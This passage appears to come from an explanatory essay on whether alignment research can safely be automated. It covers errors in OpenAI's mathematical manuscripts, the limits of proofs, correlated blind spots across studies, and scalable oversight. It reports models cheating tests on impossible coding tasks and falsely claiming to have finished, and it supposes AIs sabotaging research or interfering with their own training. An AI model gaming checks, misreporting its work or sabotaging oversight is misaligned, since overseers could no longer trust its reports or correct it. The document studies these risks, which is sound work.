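Readers soon found errors. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Leech and colleagues point out that such repairs are normal in advanced mathematics.

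Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the 700 AI mathematical works that OpenAI published to be correct or fixable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge how reliable the model is.

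Reading the proofs has become a bottleneck. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague could not understand the manuscript on a favorite problem. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof about another famous problem, Yang–Mills theory, but held back the 1,147-page text. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it.

### Proofs and experiments about AI

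Mathematicians at least agree on what would count as a correct answer. Hubinger and colleagues doubted, with good reason, that proofs would be enough for alignment. To prove that an AI is safe, somebody has to define safety formally. Even a perfect proof that an AI will never send a command to a weapon would not rule out the AI persuading a person to send it.

A theorem also has premises, which may not hold in practice. "If the training data covers every situation the AI will meet, the AI will behave as intended" might be provable for some kind of system, but no real training data covers every situation. A manipulative author can therefore choose definitions and premises that make a true theorem misleading, without having to fool the proof checker.

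In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn imagines a textbook from the year 4000 containing proofs that its methods produce aligned AI. He suggests testing the proofs with proof checkers that people build themselves, so that nobody has to trust the checks described in the prompt. The checkers would expose a false proof, but people would still have to judge whether the definitions are right.

People mostly need experiments to check claims about how real AI systems behave. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some work, researchers only have to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. In what he calls normal science, they also have to interpret results and choose the next experiment, but further experiments can correct a bad interpretation. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant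 future, people think and argue without ever seeing the answer.

Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of judging normal science but a weak one of judging conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. He counts much alignment research as normal science. For example, a reader can test a predicted training method by using it to train a small model, as Anthropic's automated researchers did with their own methods. But someone still has to decide what success on a small model implies about a much more capable one.

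### Tasks that people judge badly

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if none of the AIs involved is trying to deceive them. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Fuzzy tasks can be easy to judge. For example, people recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to say exactly how.

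The concern is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Adding reviewers would help if their mistakes were random, but if they all share a mistaken assumption, a larger panel only makes them more confident.

Alignment research contains such tasks because researchers can't measure the property they care about. They can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does. Instead, they test whether it answers honestly, examine its internal activations, or experiment on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the powerful AI from the results.

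Scientists often judge research badly. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. They were able to correct the mistake because they kept testing the idea with experiments. In alignment research, a mistake might not be exposed until a misaligned AI is released, when it may be too late to correct anything.

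Reviewers can miss an error even within a single paper. For example, researchers might report that a training method makes a model more honest when their test only measures whether its answers sound honest. Reviewers who trust the test would approve the paper. Bowkis and colleagues note that models also misreport their own work, especially on difficult tasks. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures are fairly easy to catch because the tasks are clearly defined.

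People can also make errors when they combine papers that are individually sound. Before releasing a new AI, developers need to estimate the probability that it is secretly pursuing its own aims. No single experiment is likely to settle this, so they have to combine many uncertain results, which may be uncertain for the same reason.

### Five studies with one blind spot

Suppose a safety method has a serious flaw, and each of five studies has a 0.2 chance of missing it. If the studies are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If they share a weakness, so that either all of them detect the flaw or none does, the chance is still 0.2.

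A partial overlap is almost as bad. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a shared assumption hides the flaw from every study. If it doesn't, each study independently has about a 0.11 chance of missing the flaw, so the overall chance that a single study misses it is still 0.2. The chance that all five miss it is then about 0.1, more than 300 times the chance for five independent studies. Adding a hundred more studies with the same assumption would not bring it below 0.1.

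The difference affects what developers should conclude. The table shows the chance that the method is flawed after five studies have found no flaw, if that chance was 50% beforehand and the studies never report a flaw that isn't there.

| How the studies are related | Chance that all five miss a flaw | Chance that the method is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.032% | 0.032% |
| 10% chance of a shared blind spot | 10% | 9% |
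| One shared blind spot | 20% | 17% |

Each study in the table is equally good on its own, so reviewers who check them one at a time would not notice the difference. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all find a new AI safe but rely on the same theory of how language models adopt personas. If the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong. OpenAI's sign error had the same effect on a small scale, because three manuscripts depended on one argument.

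Papers can share a weakness because the same AI wrote them, because their reviewers have the same biases, or because they use the same methods. New shared weaknesses can also appear as AI changes. Ten papers might reasonably assume that an AI can't interfere with its own training, and if the next AI learns to do so, all ten become unreliable at once. Developers could base their decision on a few key papers so that they have fewer shared weaknesses to check for, but then they have to trust whoever chose the papers.

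Jermyn's proposal to compare several versions of the predicted textbook has the same weakness, even if no AI author is deceiving the reader. If two versions contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the model's own errors about AI could appear in every version.

Comparing textbooks from separately trained models might help more. But those models would have learned from much of the same human writing, including its mistakes.

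### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in research by AI agents than in human research, though they don't claim that human research is free of these problems. Not all five reasons apply to a pure predictor.

If a model is trained on human approval and people reward research that seems correct to them, training removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they don't. Text prediction doesn't reward a model for convincing anybody. However, users can reintroduce the problem by generating a hundred papers and keeping the most convincing one, or by conditioning the model on a panel having endorsed the paper. Human authors also write to persuade, so a predictor will imitate some of that, and if it predicts a misaligned author, the paper could be deliberately misleading.

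AI systems may also make mistakes that people don't expect. An agent might save a test for hidden aims in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A model that predicts people accurately should mostly make human mistakes, which reviewers know how to look for. Where its predictions are poor, its mistakes may be less familiar. Reviewers also wouldn't normally suspect that a paper's experiments never took place.

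Correlated errors are as much of a problem with a predictor as with a group of agents, because the same network generates every paper even if a user asks for papers by fifty different researchers. Volume is also a problem with both. They can produce papers without stopping, and reviewers with hundreds to read have less time for each one and more connections between them to consider.

Finally, an AI may produce arguments that no human can follow. This problem should matter least for a predictor that stays within the limit Hubinger and colleagues recommend, because people can probably understand a text that other people could have written. This advantage disappears if the model starts predicting an AI author.

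Agents can spread an error further when they design the benchmarks as well as the methods. A flaw in a benchmark then affects every method that later agents optimize for it. A flawed benchmark in a predicted paper could spread errors the same way if researchers adopted it.

### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Carlsmith thinks there is a "real shot" at safely automating alignment research. His approach requires only AIs that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, so people would not have to evaluate the work of a superintelligence. Those AIs could then help with what comes next. Anyone who believes that people could solve the problem alone already assumes that people can recognize a good solution when a colleague finds one.

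He admits that knowing the colleague helps. People judge a paper partly by its content and partly by the process that produced it, including whether the author was honestly trying to get the answer right. They have less of this second kind of evidence about an AI. The less able they are to judge the content, the more they have to rely on understanding how the AI behaves.

Carlsmith considers a process very close to predicted research. Developers would train an AI to imitate a top researcher, Bob, so well that they could trust it to act like Bob even on questions where they can't check its answers. This would quickly give them an automated researcher. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this can work, but thinks experiments could help answer it. For example, developers could train the AI on Bob's early papers and compare its output with his later ones. Even if the AI imitated Bob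 well on topics that people can check, it would still need to do so on topics they can't.

His main suggestion is to automate normal science first. Companies could then run enormous numbers of experiments on methods for checking AI work, including better tools for examining a model's internals, and use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research. He expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluation anyway, because they also want AI to do biology, physics and product design, but that effort might come too late for alignment.

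Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that empirical work is easy to separate from the rest. An agent that searches a model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret the results. Together, these choices determine whether the experiment means anything, even though each looks like a technical detail. Carlsmith agrees that the final case for safety is partly conceptual. He differs from them mainly on how much of this conceptual work people can do before they need AI help with it.

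Deliberate sabotage by the AIs doing the research would make all of these checks less reliable.

### Training on what people can check

If people can't reliably judge the hardest tasks, developers could train a model on related tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a model learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and developers hope it can then design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. But if the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the model learns to predict the results of flawed tests.

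Checking whether the skill carried over is also hard, because it requires judging the harder task. The forecasting system by Wen and colleagues kept some of its skill on unpublished ideas, which is encouraging, but experiments had settled those cases too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* reports less encouraging tests, in which misleading data made methods trained on easy questions less reliable.

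### Getting help with the checking

Scalable oversight means using AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone. The AI can divide a large question into smaller ones. In a debate, two AIs argue about an answer, and a person settles the dispute by judging one decisive point. Suppose a proof has a thousand steps and one of them is wrong. If one AI points to step 412 and the other defends it, the person only has to check that step.

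This works well when one bad step is enough to refute the whole argument. But a safety assessment may depend on how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the question is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research. The answers to the parts are also probabilities, which people have to combine without treating related evidence as independent. Existing methods don't solve this problem well, so using them could repeat the mistake in the five-studies example.

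Carlsmith adds that a crowd of people with no training in physics probably could not evaluate a new paper on string theory by splitting it up. Experts judging research far beyond their own level might be in the same position.

AI reviewers can already find real problems, as they did in the test by Kirgis and colleagues and in the Navier–Stokes lemma. But in both cases, experts understood the subject well enough to confirm the criticism.

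Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions where somebody knows the answer. Non-experts could judge papers with AI help, and researchers could compare their verdicts with those of experts. Researchers could also use projects that finished after a model's training cutoff to test whether the model makes the right judgments without having read the outcome. In another test, one team would have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team would look for them with AI help.

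Another proposal is to have an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain its main lessons. The agent would be scored on how well a separate AI, reading only those studies, could predict the conclusions of the original papers. Human reviewers would then have much less to read and fewer connections to consider. The method would not remove an error that all the original papers shared, because the agent could score well by repeating it in the new studies.
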